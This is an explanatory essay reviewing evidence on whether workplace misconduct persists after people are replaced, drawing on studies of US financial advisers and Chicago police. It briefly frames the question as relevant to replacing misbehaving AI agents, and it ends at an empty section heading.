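# Does corporate misconduct persist when the people are replaced? Evidence from human organizations and its use for AI workforces

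## What would it mean for misconduct to live in people or in an institution?

Organizational misconduct is when people break a law, a professional rule or a duty to clients in the course of their work. For example, a broker trades without a client's permission, or a finance department misstates the year's earnings. When a case becomes public, the organization's leaders can replace people, from the individual offender up to the chief executive or a whole department. They can also change the institution, meaning the pay, targets, rules, clients and supervision that affect whoever holds the job. They can do both, but dismissals are quicker and easier to show to the public, which is a good reason to ask whether they work.

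Firms have begun to give jobs to AI agents, so the question now applies to AI as well. If an agent misbehaves, the firm can put a different model in the same job and leave its instructions, tools and targets unchanged. Whether that would help depends on some of the same things that determine whether firing a broker helps. The evidence on humans is much older and more extensive, so it makes sense to start there, though parts of it may not carry over to AI.

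Turnover means that people leave an organization and others replace them. Persistence means that misconduct continues at a similar rate after the people involved have been replaced. Researchers rarely observe misconduct directly, so they count complaints, fines, lawsuits and dismissals, which cover only the misconduct that somebody reported or punished.

### What each view predicts

On the people view, some individuals offend wherever they work and most never do, so misconduct should fall when the offenders leave. On the institution view, the job produces the offence, and almost anyone in it would offend at about the same rate. On the mixed view, misconduct requires both a susceptible person and a bad incentive. For example, a broker with few scruples would behave well enough on a flat salary but not on commission, while a scrupulous broker would behave well on either.

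| | Institution kept | Institution changed |
|---|---|---|
| **People kept** | All three views: misconduct continues | People view: it continues. Institution view: it falls. Mixed view: it falls |
| **People replaced** | People view: it falls. Institution view: it continues. Mixed view: it depends on who the newcomers are | All three views: it falls |

The people view also assumes that the newcomers are less prone to misconduct than those who left. If a firm fires its sales staff and scraps its commission plan in the same month, the misconduct may well stop, but nobody will know which change stopped it. Separating the two explanations requires cases in which only the people or only the institution changed, and these are fairly rare.

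The mixed view is the hardest to understand from the table, so an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose a branch has 100 staff, 10 of them susceptible, and each of the 10 has a one-in-five chance of offending in a given year under the current sales targets and no chance without them. The branch then expects two cases a year. If the firm replaces all 100 people with recruits from the same labour market, about 10 of the recruits will also be susceptible, and the expected number will still be two. If it replaces only the two people it caught, eight susceptible staff remain and the recruits add 0.2 susceptible staff on average, so the expected number falls to about 1.6. Scrapping the targets reduces it to zero without replacing anyone. But if the pay plan attracts susceptible applicants, so that 20 of every 100 recruits are susceptible, replacing the whole staff doubles the expected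 number to four.

"Changing the institution" is a vague phrase, because much of what staff respond to is not in the pay plan or the rulebook. In *Regulating for ethical culture*, Treviño, Haidt and Filabi (2018) review research on the components of an organization's ethical culture and argue that regulators who want to use culture must also assess it. That seems right, because a firm can rewrite its code of conduct without changing what its staff respond to.

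There is decent evidence that both people and institutions matter. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) pooled over 30 years of research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They sorted the sources of unethical choices at work into the individual (the bad apple), the moral issue (the bad case) and the organizational environment (the bad barrel), and concluded that such choices have several sources at once. They also found, unexpectedly, that several of the variables predicted people's behavior better than their intentions, and suggested that some unethical conduct is more impulsive than calculated.

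*Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a later evidence review, reports that the meta-analysis covered 136 studies. It describes the link between unethical behaviour and Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical and manipulative, as moderate. It also gives a moderate rating to the link with the ethical climate that staff perceive. Unethical choices were more common where people thought everyone at work looked out for themselves, and less common where they saw concern for others or respect for rules. The mere existence of a code of ethics had very little effect, though enforcing one had a moderate effect.

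So misconduct doesn't seem to live purely in people or purely in the institution. But these findings are mostly about which traits and climates go with unethical choices, and a firm deciding whom to fire needs to know how the rate of misconduct would change if those people left. Where the underlying studies are surveys, a link between climate and conduct could even arise because people who like bending rules gather in the same firms and create that climate.

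### Why colleagues misbehave alike

Suppose one branch of a brokerage draws five times as many complaints as another of the same size. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) lists three possible reasons. The first is selection, in which people prone to misconduct chose the same employer or the employer chose them. The second is peer influence, which the paper calls contagion, in which a person's misconduct rises because of what colleagues do. The third is a shared environment, in which the same targets, clients and supervision push everyone in the branch the same way.

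The three reasons lead to different advice. If selection causes the misconduct, dismissals help if the firm also changes whom it hires. If peer influence causes it, removing an offender early can prevent colleagues' offences as well as his own, but removing him late may do little because his colleagues have already picked up the habit. If the environment causes it, the firm can dismiss people every year and still see the same number of cases.

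Dimmock and colleagues take their list from the economist Charles Manski, whose categories differ slightly. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, groups selection and shared environment as "correlated effects", since in neither case do people influence one another. He divides social influence into two kinds. In an endogenous interaction, a person responds to what the group does, and in a contextual interaction, to what its members are like, such as their age or background. Only endogenous interactions create feedback. In his example, a school tutors some of its pupils. If achievement spreads from pupil to pupil, the programme also helps those who got no tutoring, and their gains in turn help the tutored pupils.

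These are hard to tell apart using data on who did what. Manski calls this the reflection problem and explains it most plainly in his 2006 lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but knows nothing about optics, cannot work out whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something outside moves both, however long they watch.

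This matters for a firm because the same remedy can be twice as effective in one branch as in another with the same rate of misconduct. Let *a* be the yearly number of cases per 100 staff if colleagues had no effect on one another, and let *b* be the strength of peer influence, so that each person's expected rate is *a* plus *b* times the branch average *m*. Averaging over the branch gives *m* = *a* + *bm*, and therefore *m* = *a*/(1 − *b*), as long as *b* is below one. An investigator who sees only that *m* is 4 can't tell whether *a* is 4 and *b* is zero, or *a* is 2 and *b* is one half, in which case peer influence doubles the underlying rate. If dismissals and careful hiring lower *a* by 1, the rate falls from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 4 to 2 in the second.

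Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyses a more general version with measured personal characteristics. He shows that data on behaviour fail to pin down *b* in several ordinary situations, such as when the characteristics that matter have the same average in every group. In the 2000 paper, he also points out a cruder mistake. A researcher who looks for contagion by regressing each person's behaviour on their group's average will find a slope of exactly one, whatever the groups are, because the average is calculated from those same behaviours. The result will therefore look like contagion even when there is none.

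A raw before-and-after comparison has the same weakness, because either result fits several explanations. Suppose a branch dismisses its offenders and complaints fall. The offenders may have been the whole problem, others may have been following their example, or the scandal may also have brought closer supervision and made clients warier. If complaints do not fall, the targets may be the cause, but it's equally possible that the remaining staff had already learned the practice or that the firm hired more people like those it dismissed.

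Even solid evidence of peer influence would not show why people copy their peers. Manski distinguishes people who copy others because they prefer to act alike from people who copy because they have learned something. A new broker might churn accounts (trade them needlessly to earn commission) because it carries no stigma in his office, or because he has noticed that nobody gets caught. New information, such as a well-publicized prosecution, could change his mind in the second case but should have no effect in the first.

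### How mergers, lotteries and job moves help

What researchers need is some event that changes a person's colleagues, or a person's employer, for reasons unrelated to that person's own honesty.

Mergers come close. Suppose two brokerages, each with offices in Boston and Chicago, merge and combine their offices in each city. Advisers from the first firm get new colleagues in both cities, but only the new colleagues in Boston have a history of fraud. Any new pay plan or head-office policy applies in both cities, so if the first firm's Boston advisers then offend more than its Chicago advisers, firm-wide changes cannot be the reason. Dimmock and colleagues made this comparison across many mergers, using fixed effects (statistical terms that here account for everything common to one merging firm), and found that advisers offended more when their new colleagues had such a history. The design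 is less able to rule out differences between local managers, which they had to check separately.

Lotteries deal with selection more thoroughly. Frake and Harmon (2024), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct*, use a lottery that assigned Chicago police applicants to training cohorts. Nobody chose who joined which cohort, so the cohorts should have differed in honesty at the start only by chance. If recruits from one cohort later behave worse than chance would explain, the cause must have come after the draw. The lottery alone cannot identify that cause, because members of a cohort share training as well as one another's company. Separating peer influence from shared environment takes further evidence about what each cohort experienced.

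Another method, called a movers design, follows people as they change employers. If an adviser draws complaints at both a strict firm and a lax one, that points to the adviser, whereas a record that comes to resemble each new employer's points to the employer. Researchers can use the same logic to estimate how much misconduct is attributable to supervisors and how much to firms. The method's main weakness is that people don't change jobs at random. An adviser may leave because his firm was about to catch him, and the firm that hires him may be unusually tolerant of misconduct.

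### Detection and luck

Records of misconduct can mislead because new managers may change how much is detected without changing how much occurs, or may move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a branch has 10 offences a year and the old manager's checks catch one in five, so the record shows two. Under a stricter manager, offences fall to six and the checks catch half of them, so the record shows three. Recorded misconduct has risen by 50%, although actual misconduct has fallen by 40%. A manager who discourages reporting can produce the reverse, so that the record improves for a while as misconduct increases.

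Dimmock and colleagues measure misconduct by counting written customer complaints, which US brokerages must report to the regulator. They exclude complaints that clients withdrew or arbitrators dismissed. Because clients make the complaints, the count depends less on how hard a branch manager looks for misconduct. It still depends on clients noticing, which may take years if the fraud is subtle.

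The other trap is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Consider a branch of 100 staff in which each person has the same 2% chance of offending in any year, so the branch averages two cases a year. One year it has five by chance. The firm fires the five offenders and hires five people with the same 2% chance. The expected figure for the next year is two, as it would have been if the firm had fired nobody. The record will probably show a drop of around 60%, even though the dismissals achieved nothing.

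A branch like that has five or more cases in about one year in twenty, so a company with 200 such branches should expect around ten of them to have a year that bad every year. Head office will step in at those branches, and in about 95% of them the next year's count will be below five whatever head office does. Executives who judge dismissals by their own experience will therefore tend to conclude that dismissals work.

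To avoid this error, a study needs a comparison group of branches that had an equally bad year but kept their staff. In the example, those branches would also have dropped to about two cases, so the dismissals would no longer appear to have worked. Barends and colleagues rate a before-and-after study without a control group as "limited" evidence of cause and effect, one with a control group as moderate, and a randomized trial as high.

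## Do dismissed offenders take misconduct to their next employer?

A firm that dismisses an offender may only be passing the problem to another firm. This is hard to check in most professions because there is no public record of who offended and where they worked next. US financial advisers are an exception. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that Congress authorized to oversee brokers, runs BrokerCheck, a website where anyone can look up an adviser's employers, customer disputes and penalties.

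*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to measure misconduct and examine how it affected advisers' careers. Most of the detail is in the working paper of the same title (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016, revised 2017), which covers about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015.

FINRA sorts the entries on an adviser's record into 23 categories, and Egan and colleagues count six of them as misconduct. These are customer disputes that were settled, customer disputes that ended in an award or judgment, final regulatory actions, final civil actions, concluded criminal cases, and departures from a firm after allegations of wrongdoing. They leave out personal bankruptcies, pending complaints, and complaints that the customer lost or withdrew. A settlement doesn't prove guilt, since a firm may pay to end a weak case. But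 the median payment was $40,000 and the mean about $550,000, so most settlements probably involved more than clerical errors.

On this measure, 0.6% of advisers get a new misconduct entry in a given year, and about 7% have at least one on their record. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% of advisers have one.

### How often offenders repeat

Roughly a third of advisers with a record are repeat offenders according to the published abstract, and 27% according to the body of the working paper. Both figures are far above the 2% or so of offenders who would have a second entry by the end of the data if misconduct occurred at random among all advisers at 0.6% a year. Medical malpractice looks much more random. Its annual rate is similar, at about 1%, but it involves more than half of US physicians at some point.

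The study is best known for finding that prior offenders are about five times as likely to offend, but accounts differ on the comparison group. The working paper's abstract compares them with the average adviser. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, a summary of the research by Matvos and Seru (2019), compares them with similar advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. The published paper's abstract omits the figure.

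The regressions support the first version. In a given year, advisers with a misconduct record were 2.40 percentage points more likely to get a new entry than advisers without one. Adding this to the industry average of 0.60% gives 3.0%, five times the average. This comparison does not account for which firm the advisers worked for. When Egan and colleagues compared advisers within the same firm, county and year, and adjusted for experience and qualifications, the gap was 1.90 points.

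About 7% of advisers have a record, so a gap of 2.40 points implies a yearly rate of roughly 2.8% for prior offenders and a little over 0.4% for everyone else. Prior offenders are then nearly five times as likely to offend as the average adviser and more than six times as likely as an adviser with a clean record. With the 1.90-point gap, those ratios fall to about four and five. The second version is therefore also close to correct if the comparison is with colleagues who have no record.

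Prior offenders are so few that they account for only about a third of new misconduct cases. If every firm replaced them with typical advisers who have clean records, new cases would fall by a little over a quarter.

### Where offenders go

The table follows 100 advisers who received a new misconduct entry and 100 who did not, using Egan and colleagues' turnover rates.

| In the following year | New misconduct | No new misconduct |
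|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the same firm | 52 | 81 |
| Joined another firm in the industry | 21 | 10 |
| Left the industry for at least a year | 27 | 9 |

About half of offenders leave their jobs, and 44% of those who leave (21 of 48) find work in the industry within a year. These departures include resignations and retirements as well as dismissals.

The 48% figure probably also overstates how strict firms were. One of the six kinds of misconduct is a departure after allegations, which makes up about 30% of new entries, so misconduct and leaving are partly linked by definition. Among offenders with a recorded payment to a client, only 27% left within the year, and about two-thirds of those who left found another job in the industry. Firms were stricter in serious cases, and between 44% and 50% of offenders left when the allegation was something like fraud, forgery or unauthorized trading.

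Firms also don't choose whom to dismiss purely by the harm done. Matvos and Seru report that 55% of women left their firm after misconduct, compared with 46% of men, although the women's misconduct cost firms less on average.

Compared with other people who left the same firm in the same year, the offenders who found new jobs generally joined firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less and employed about 1,900 fewer advisers. Those firms also had a yearly misconduct rate 0.53 percentage points higher, a large difference given the industry average of 0.60%.

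Advisers with clean records may often change jobs because a better firm wants them, which would make any offender's move look bad by comparison. Egan and colleagues therefore looked at firms that dissolved, where everyone had to find new work. Offenders were 16 to 23 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to find another job in the industry, and those who did still joined firms where misconduct was more common, by 0.34 percentage points.

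### Why some firms hire them

Egan and colleagues propose that an adviser fired for cheating a client can find work at another firm because some firms' clients are less informed than others'. If every firm were equally worried about its reputation, none would hire him. BrokerCheck is public, but some clients have never heard of it or can't interpret what they find there. A firm with well-informed clients fires an offender because keeping him would lose it business, while a firm with poorly informed clients loses much less and can hire him cheaply. Some firms therefore come to specialize in misconduct, and dismissed offenders move to them. The prospect of being rehired also makes dismissal a weaker deterrent.

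Firms' hiring fits this account. When the share of a firm's advisers who received a misconduct entry in one year was one percentage point higher, the share of recently disciplined people among its recruits the next year was about 0.7 points higher. The evidence on firing is weaker. Misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving by about 33 percentage points at an average firm and by about 24 points at a firm whose misconduct rate was one standard deviation above the mean. That nine-point difference falls to about four when the comparison is within the same firm, county and year.

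Misconduct was also more common at firms that served ordinary households and in counties with more people over 65 and fewer college graduates. InvestmentNews' *Where do bad brokers work and live?* (2025) describes later research that found a similar pattern, with high-risk brokers clustered in the warm states of the Southeast and Southwest, where many retirees live.

Misconduct rates can differ widely within one company. At UBS Financial Services, which advises households, 15% of advisers had a misconduct record in 2015. At UBS Securities, the same group's investment-banking arm, 1.5% did. The group is unlikely to have hired ten times the share of dishonest people for one arm as for the other, so the work and the clients probably matter a great deal. Some of the difference may come from what gets recorded, since a banker who never deals with households won't appear in their complaints. To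 check whether retail clients were better at noticing misconduct, Egan and colleagues separated cases that customers began from cases that firms or regulators began. Retail firms had more advisers with records in both categories.

These firms may "specialize" without ever setting out to exploit naive clients. They could keep or hire offenders simply for the money they bring in. An adviser who offended in one year was about 10 percentage points more likely to offend the next, and at $550,000 per settlement, firing him saves an expected $55,000 in the next year. The offenders whom firms kept brought in $52,000 more a year per adviser than those who left. Egan and colleagues compare the two figures and infer that the average firm gets the decision about right. That seems too quick, because those who left had been bringing in about $607,000 a year each, and a firm that fires such an adviser could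 lose much of that if his clients follow him.

### Advisers with clean records move too

A firm can also end up with a higher share of offenders because other people leave. In *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham studied US advisers from 2004 to 2019 and counted those with no misconduct record as honest. After misconduct at their firm, 17.8% of honest advisers left, compared with 15.3% otherwise, while the departure rate of advisers with records hardly changed. The honest advisers who left tended to join firms with less misconduct.

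Gelman and Shoham attribute this to reputation. Honest advisers were more likely to leave after misconduct if it was severe or had occurred in their own county, where their clients would be most likely to hear about it. Their response to misconduct was also stronger once their firm had joined the Broker Protocol, an agreement that makes it easier for departing advisers to take clients with them. The result also holds when the comparison is within a single firm, county and year, which makes layoffs or local economic trouble a less likely explanation.

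The effect on any one firm is small, though. A large rise in misconduct (one standard deviation) made honest advisers about 2.5 percentage points more likely to leave than colleagues with records. In a firm with 90 honest advisers and 10 with records, losing an extra 2.5% of the honest advisers would raise the share with records from 10% to about 10.2%. A firm would need many years of such departures, or a habit of filling the vacancies with other firms' offenders, to resemble those at the top of the misconduct rankings. There is some sign of such hiring, since tolerant firms hired more people with records in counties where more honest advisers left after misconduct.

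### Is it the person or the firm?

Advisers with misconduct records offend more than colleagues at the same firm, so the employer is not the whole explanation for repeat offending. After adjusting for experience and qualifications, the gap in offending between advisers with and without records is 2.27 points across the industry and 1.90 within the same firm, county and year. Differences between workplaces therefore account for only about a sixth of the gap. Repeat offenders also tend to face the same kind of allegation again, which looks like a personal habit, or at least a habit of people doing that sort of job.

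The risk of repeat misconduct fades slowly. Of advisers with a misconduct entry in one year, 11% had another the next year, about 4% had one in the fifth year, and 1.5% had one in the ninth, which is still more than twice the industry average. Some early repeats may be a single episode that produced complaints in two calendar years, but that is unlikely to explain the repeats in the ninth year.

None of this shows that misconduct is a fixed character trait. Two advisers in the same office can have quite different jobs. When Egan and colleagues controlled for the assets and revenue each adviser handled and a rating of adviser quality, the gap was 1.4 points. A record of misconduct may also change an adviser's situation. Supervisors may watch him more closely and catch more violations, or his better-informed clients may leave, and the remaining ones are easier to mislead.

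The most useful test would follow offenders who move from tolerant firms to strict ones. Egan and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would be difficult because offenders so often move the other way. Merger evidence from Dimmock and colleagues suggests that an offender's arrival may also affect his new colleagues. There is good evidence that a risk of misconduct remains with people for years after they change employers, but much less evidence on how far a better employer could reduce it.

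### Leaving one regulator for another

The table above counts advisers as out of the industry if they left FINRA's register, but they may still be selling financial products under another regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or state securities regulators oversee investment advisers, and state insurance regulators oversee insurance agents. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) combined records from several of these systems and found that a little over a third of people who left brokerage stayed under at least one other regulator. If the same share applied to offenders, about nine of the 27 who "left the industry" would still be under another regulator. The true number may be higher, because advisers were significantly more likely to switch regulators after serious misconduct.

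*Investors beware*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that nearly 11% of former FINRA members still working in financial services had a history of misconduct. Those with serious misconduct ended up disproportionately in insurance, where each state has its own rules and Honigsberg and colleagues consider oversight laxer. People who switched with a history of misconduct were also significantly more likely to offend in future. This is further evidence that some of the tendency to offend moves with the person, since the regulator had changed and often the employer had too. But the work may have changed very little. A broker who mis-sold annuities can go on selling them as an insurance agent, quite possibly on commission.

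### FINRA's rules for firms with many offenders

Matvos and Seru report that after the first version of Egan and colleagues' paper circulated, FINRA, the SEC's examiners and the Massachusetts securities regulator began to pay closer attention to firms that hire advisers with misconduct records. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules to push high-risk brokers out of the industry. One of the proposals became Rule 4111, which took effect in January 2022. Under the rule, FINRA looks each year for firms whose brokers have far more misconduct and other risk events on record than brokers at firms of similar size. It can make such a firm set aside money in a restricted account or accept other conditions. A firm that crosses the threshold for the first time may avoid these requirements by cutting staff.

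If the problem is that some firms specialize in hiring offenders dismissed elsewhere, the rule targets the right firms, because it raises the cost of doing so. But the option to cut staff encourages more dismissals, and the people dismissed will need new jobs.

Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, found that the proposals for Rule 4111 caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's register before the rule was in force. Most of them stayed in financial services, and 98% were registered with state regulators to sell insurance. But a registration doesn't prove that someone is selling insurance, and 79% of all people who leave FINRA's register already have one.

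Honigsberg and colleagues found little sign that the moves protected clients by putting brokers in work where they could do less damage. More than 90% of those who moved to insurance kept a licence to sell annuities, and those who had committed misconduct under FINRA's oversight continued to have higher rates of misconduct in insurance.

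## Do newcomers learn misconduct from the people already there?

Stratton Oakmont was an American brokerage so notorious for fraud that regulators expelled it from the industry. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, where, according to Dimmock and colleagues, their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds. FINRA has extra requirements for any firm that employs a significant number of people from firms with a disciplinary history.

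If that is what happened, an offender who changes employers does harm beyond his own repeat offences, because his new colleagues may learn from him. But the story is weak evidence on its own, because the firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may have been ones where fraud was about to increase anyway. A better test would study people who gained colleagues with bad records without choosing them, as thousands of advisers did when their firms merged.

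### One merger in three cities

In the published version of their paper (2018), Dimmock and colleagues illustrate their comparison with the example of an acquirer that has branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago. The Atlanta and Boston branches each merge with one of the target firm's branches, while the Chicago branch stays the same. Only the target's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, so the comparison tests whether the acquirer's Atlanta advisers commit more misconduct after the merger than its Boston advisers do.

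A made-up example shows why Boston is the right comparison. Suppose 1.5% of the acquirer's advisers would normally offend over three years. A new commission plan raises that by 0.5 percentage points in every branch, and the disruption of combining two offices adds another 0.2 points in Atlanta and Boston. If 2.8% of the Atlanta advisers then offend, that is 1.3 points above their past rate. Comparing them with Chicago, where the rate is 2.0%, removes the effect of the commission plan and leaves 0.8 points. Comparing them with Boston, where it is 2.2%, also removes the effect of the disruption and leaves 0.6 points, which is the part that the new colleagues could explain.

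The same comparison also accounts for the possibility that misconduct causes mergers. A firm with a bad reputation might look for a buyer with a good one, but that would affect all of the firm's branches, so it can't explain differences between them. The method does assume that firms don't choose merger partners based on what they expect to happen in particular branches.

Dimmock and colleagues applied this to 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011, which involved about 150,000 advisers. Only about a third ended up in an office with anyone from the other firm. For each of these advisers, the researchers counted complaints against the new colleagues in the three years before the merger and complaints against the adviser in the three years after it. The colleagues' records date from before they met the adviser, so he cannot have influenced those records, and Manski's reflection problem doesn't arise.

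### A large relative rise on a small base

The 2015 working paper reports that advisers were 38% more likely to offend in the three years after a merger if an above-average share of their new colleagues had offended in the three years before it. Dimmock and colleagues put the figure at 37% in the published paper. The average share was only 1.14%, so one offender was enough to put any group of up to 87 new colleagues above it. The merging firms' branches had only about seven to 15 advisers on average.

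Most advisers never offend, even with such colleagues. Across the sample, 1.80% offended in the three years after a merger. A 38% rise on that base is about 0.7 percentage points, so in a group of 1,000 advisers, about 25 would offend instead of 18. The study's direct estimate of the change is 0.6 percentage points. In Marketplace's *One bad employee might spoil whole bunch* (2018), an interview about the study, Gerken rounded the relative rise to 40%, which a listener could easily mistake for the share of exposed advisers who later offend.

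The raw figures for advisers who had clean records before the merger look like this.

| Record of the adviser's old branch | New colleagues below average | New colleagues above average |
|---|---|---|
| **Below average** | 1.51% offended | 2.42% offended |
| **Above average** | 1.99% offended | 2.41% offended |

For advisers from branches with little misconduct, having new colleagues with a worse record was associated with a 60% rise in misconduct. This is higher than the 38% figure, probably in part because the raw figures also include differences between firms. Advisers from worse branches offended less if their new colleagues had a good record, which suggests that such colleagues may help a little. However, they still offended more than advisers whose colleagues had had a good record all along.

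An adviser's own record predicts later misconduct much better than his colleagues' records do. By the same percentage-point method, advisers who had offended in the three years before the merger were about 11 points more likely to offend in the three years after it, compared with 0.6 points for advisers whose new colleagues had above-average records. But an offender may affect many colleagues. If he joins an office of 15 people and each becomes 0.6 points more likely to offend, the expected number of additional offenders is 0.09, which is close to the 0.11 he adds himself. A firm that considers only the risk that he will reoffend might therefore count only a little over half of the additional offenders it should expect from hiring him. Dimmock and colleagues similarly think penalties should reflect the harm to other advisers' clients as well as to the offender's own.

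### Chance, lax managers and local conditions

Dimmock and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether their method would find an effect where there was none. They randomly assigned each adviser to one of the branches that his firm's advisers had joined, repeated the analysis, and did this 5,000 times. The average effect was almost exactly zero, and the real effect was more than twice the largest of the 5,000. The real effect therefore depends on which branch an adviser actually joined. Because branches differ in their managers, procedures and local clients as well as their advisers, the researchers needed separate tests to distinguish the influence of colleagues from these other differences.

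The advisers may have come under a lax supervisor who had allowed misconduct in the branch all along. When Dimmock and colleagues controlled for whether a supervisor in the new branch had offended, the effect of the other colleagues hardly changed, and the supervisor's record made no clear difference. The result was also nearly the same when they excluded all supervisors. These findings make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a supervisor with a clean record can still let others do as they like.

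Poor controls at the branch, such as a habit of approving trades without checking them, might instead explain the effect. Dimmock and colleagues reasoned that the acquirer's procedures would usually survive a merger, so poor controls should affect the target's advisers, who have to work under new procedures, much more than the acquirer's advisers. They found no such difference. The effect also remained when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county, so differences between towns are unlikely to explain it.

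Some evidence suggests that people learn more from colleagues who resemble them. The effect was larger when an adviser's new colleagues included an offender within five years of his age, and also when they included one of his ethnicity. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The researchers also had to infer ethnicity from surnames, and about 90% of the advisers were white. The pattern still favors learning over bad branch controls as an explanation, since it is hard to see why bad controls would affect an adviser more when the offender is close to his age.

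Manski gives two reasons why people might copy their coworkers. They may learn something from them, or they may want to act as they do. Dimmock and colleagues describe both reasons but don't try to separate them, so the study does not establish which was at work.

The influence did not wear off quickly. In the working paper, the effect is about as large over the five years after the merger as over the first three. Colleagues' older offences seem to matter less. When the researchers counted offences from the ten years before the merger, the effect was roughly half as large.

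### Recruits who train together

Frake and Harmon followed Chicago police officers for much longer than five years to test imprinting, the idea that beliefs people pick up during a short, sensitive period, such as the first months of a job, stay with them long after their surroundings change. A recruit who trains among people who treat misconduct as normal may come to see it as normal too. Moving to a well-behaved unit may not change his mind, because people usually hide misconduct and he can assume his new colleagues are hiding theirs.

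Chicago's lottery sets the order in which applicants enter the police academy as places open. An applicant who can't start with the assigned cohort must reapply. Military veterans and the children of people who died in active service get priority, so the draw isn't perfectly random. Recruits then spend about six months in classrooms and six to twelve months in the field with training officers.

Frake and Harmon studied 11,121 officers from 266 cohorts who joined between 1980 and 2017. For each officer, they counted complaints against the other members of the cohort during training. The average was about 23, with a standard deviation of 25, so some cohorts had far more complaints than others. They then compared officers who started in the same year but in different cohorts.

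Officers whose cohort-mates had one standard deviation more complaints received about 5% more complaints themselves over the rest of their careers. The average officer received 0.55 complaints a year, so over 25 years the increase comes to roughly 0.7 complaints on top of 14. The effect shrank over the first decade of a career and then levelled off.

That effect is small, but it lasted even though graduates of a cohort go to 25 different districts. All cohorts in a given year have much the same instructors, so Frake and Harmon think that the recruits influenced one another. But they acknowledge that cohort-mates may stay friends after graduation and still influence one another years later, so the effect may not come from training.

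There is good evidence that they do, though officers can also affect one another's conduct without teaching one another anything. Holz, Rivera and Ba, in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, used the same lottery to examine what happened after an officer was hurt on duty. Officers who had attended the academy with the injured officer were 7% more likely to use force in the following week, and more likely to injure suspects. Because the effect was concentrated in a short period, Holz and colleagues attribute it to emotion rather than learning. The result shows that academy classmates still influence one another on the job, which makes it harder to be sure that the 5% is a lasting effect of training.

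### Sergeants and their officers

Some of these recruits later became sergeants. At least 70% of promotions to sergeant depend on an exam, and the city's Police Accountability Task Force found that an officer's disciplinary record plays no part in the process. A recruit who learned misconduct can therefore be promoted to supervise others.

Chicago reassigns police officers to supervising sergeants each January, and about 90% of the pairings change. Frake and Harmon used this to compare the same officer under different sergeants, with data on 1,173 sergeants and 10,085 officers from 2009 to 2017. An officer received between 6.9% and 8.4% more complaints in a year when his sergeant had one standard deviation more complaints from the previous five years. Officers were not randomly assigned to sergeants, but commanders told federal investigators that they did not use complaint histories in making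 assignments, and an officer's complaints in one year did not predict what kind of sergeant he got the next.

New officers were the most susceptible. Frake and Harmon estimate that the effect was more than twice the average in an officer's first year and disappeared after about 22 years of service. The effect was also about twice as large for officers whose academy cohort was one standard deviation above average in complaints. On the mixed view, a bad sergeant has more effect on people already inclined to misbehave.

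Unlike the academy's effect, a sergeant's effect faded once the officer moved to another sergeant, and was then too small to distinguish from zero. It also varied with the timing of the officer's annual review, which the sergeant gives in a quarter that depends on when the officer joined the force. Before the review, officers under a sergeant with a worse record had about 12% more complaints. Afterward, the difference was about 3% and no longer statistically significant. This looks more like officers adapting to their working environment, by doing what they think the sergeant will reward or tolerate before he grades them, than like learning.

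Frake and Harmon also tested the whole chain, from a sergeant's academy cohort to the officers he supervised decades later. In one version of the analysis, a sergeant whose cohort had one standard deviation more complaints had subordinates with about 9% more complaints. The increase was somewhat smaller in another version. This supports a link, but its size is doubtful because the method implies that sergeants have several times more influence than the simpler comparison suggests. Frake and Harmon think this discrepancy is probably due to imprecision.

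They also estimate that misconduct across the department would fall by about 8% if officers who trained in the worst quarter of cohorts had trained in the best quarter instead. Replacing the quarter of sergeants with the most complaints by sergeants with few would reduce it by about 3%. Even if the department could do both, roughly nine-tenths of complaints would remain, so what officers pick up from their training cohorts and sergeants can't be the main source of misconduct in Chicago.

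### What a complaint measures

Most of the complaints in the Chicago data are unproven, and the department upheld only about 9%. Anyone can file a complaint, but they have to sign an affidavit and can be prosecuted for deliberately lying. Based on the rates that Frake and Harmon report, fewer than three complaints in 1,000 led to an officer being dismissed or otherwise leaving, so nearly all of the officers who drew complaints stayed to work with the next set of recruits.

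Officers who make more arrests might attract more complaints without behaving any worse, so recruits could be learning hard work rather than misconduct. Frake and Harmon looked at arrests, salaries and awards, and found no clear link between these and complaints against the cohort or the sergeant. They also cite earlier research which found that complaints predict civil rights lawsuits.

Bad cohorts might also teach recruits to intimidate victims into not complaining. Complaints would then understate those recruits' misconduct, and the true effect would be larger than 5%. Or cohorts might teach recruits to be careless about getting caught, in which case the true effect would be smaller. To check, Frake and Harmon separately analyzed complaints by the public, reports by other officers, and reports by the officer concerned. The academy result was similar for all three. The result for sergeants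 did not hold for complaints by other officers, possibly because those are rare.

The types of complaint are also consistent with an effect on recruits' conduct. Recruits from cohorts with many complaints about force later received more complaints about force, illegal searches and verbal abuse. Sergeants affected fewer types of complaint, and their effect was strongest for illegal searches and criminal misconduct.

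### London, Dallas and a survey of recruits

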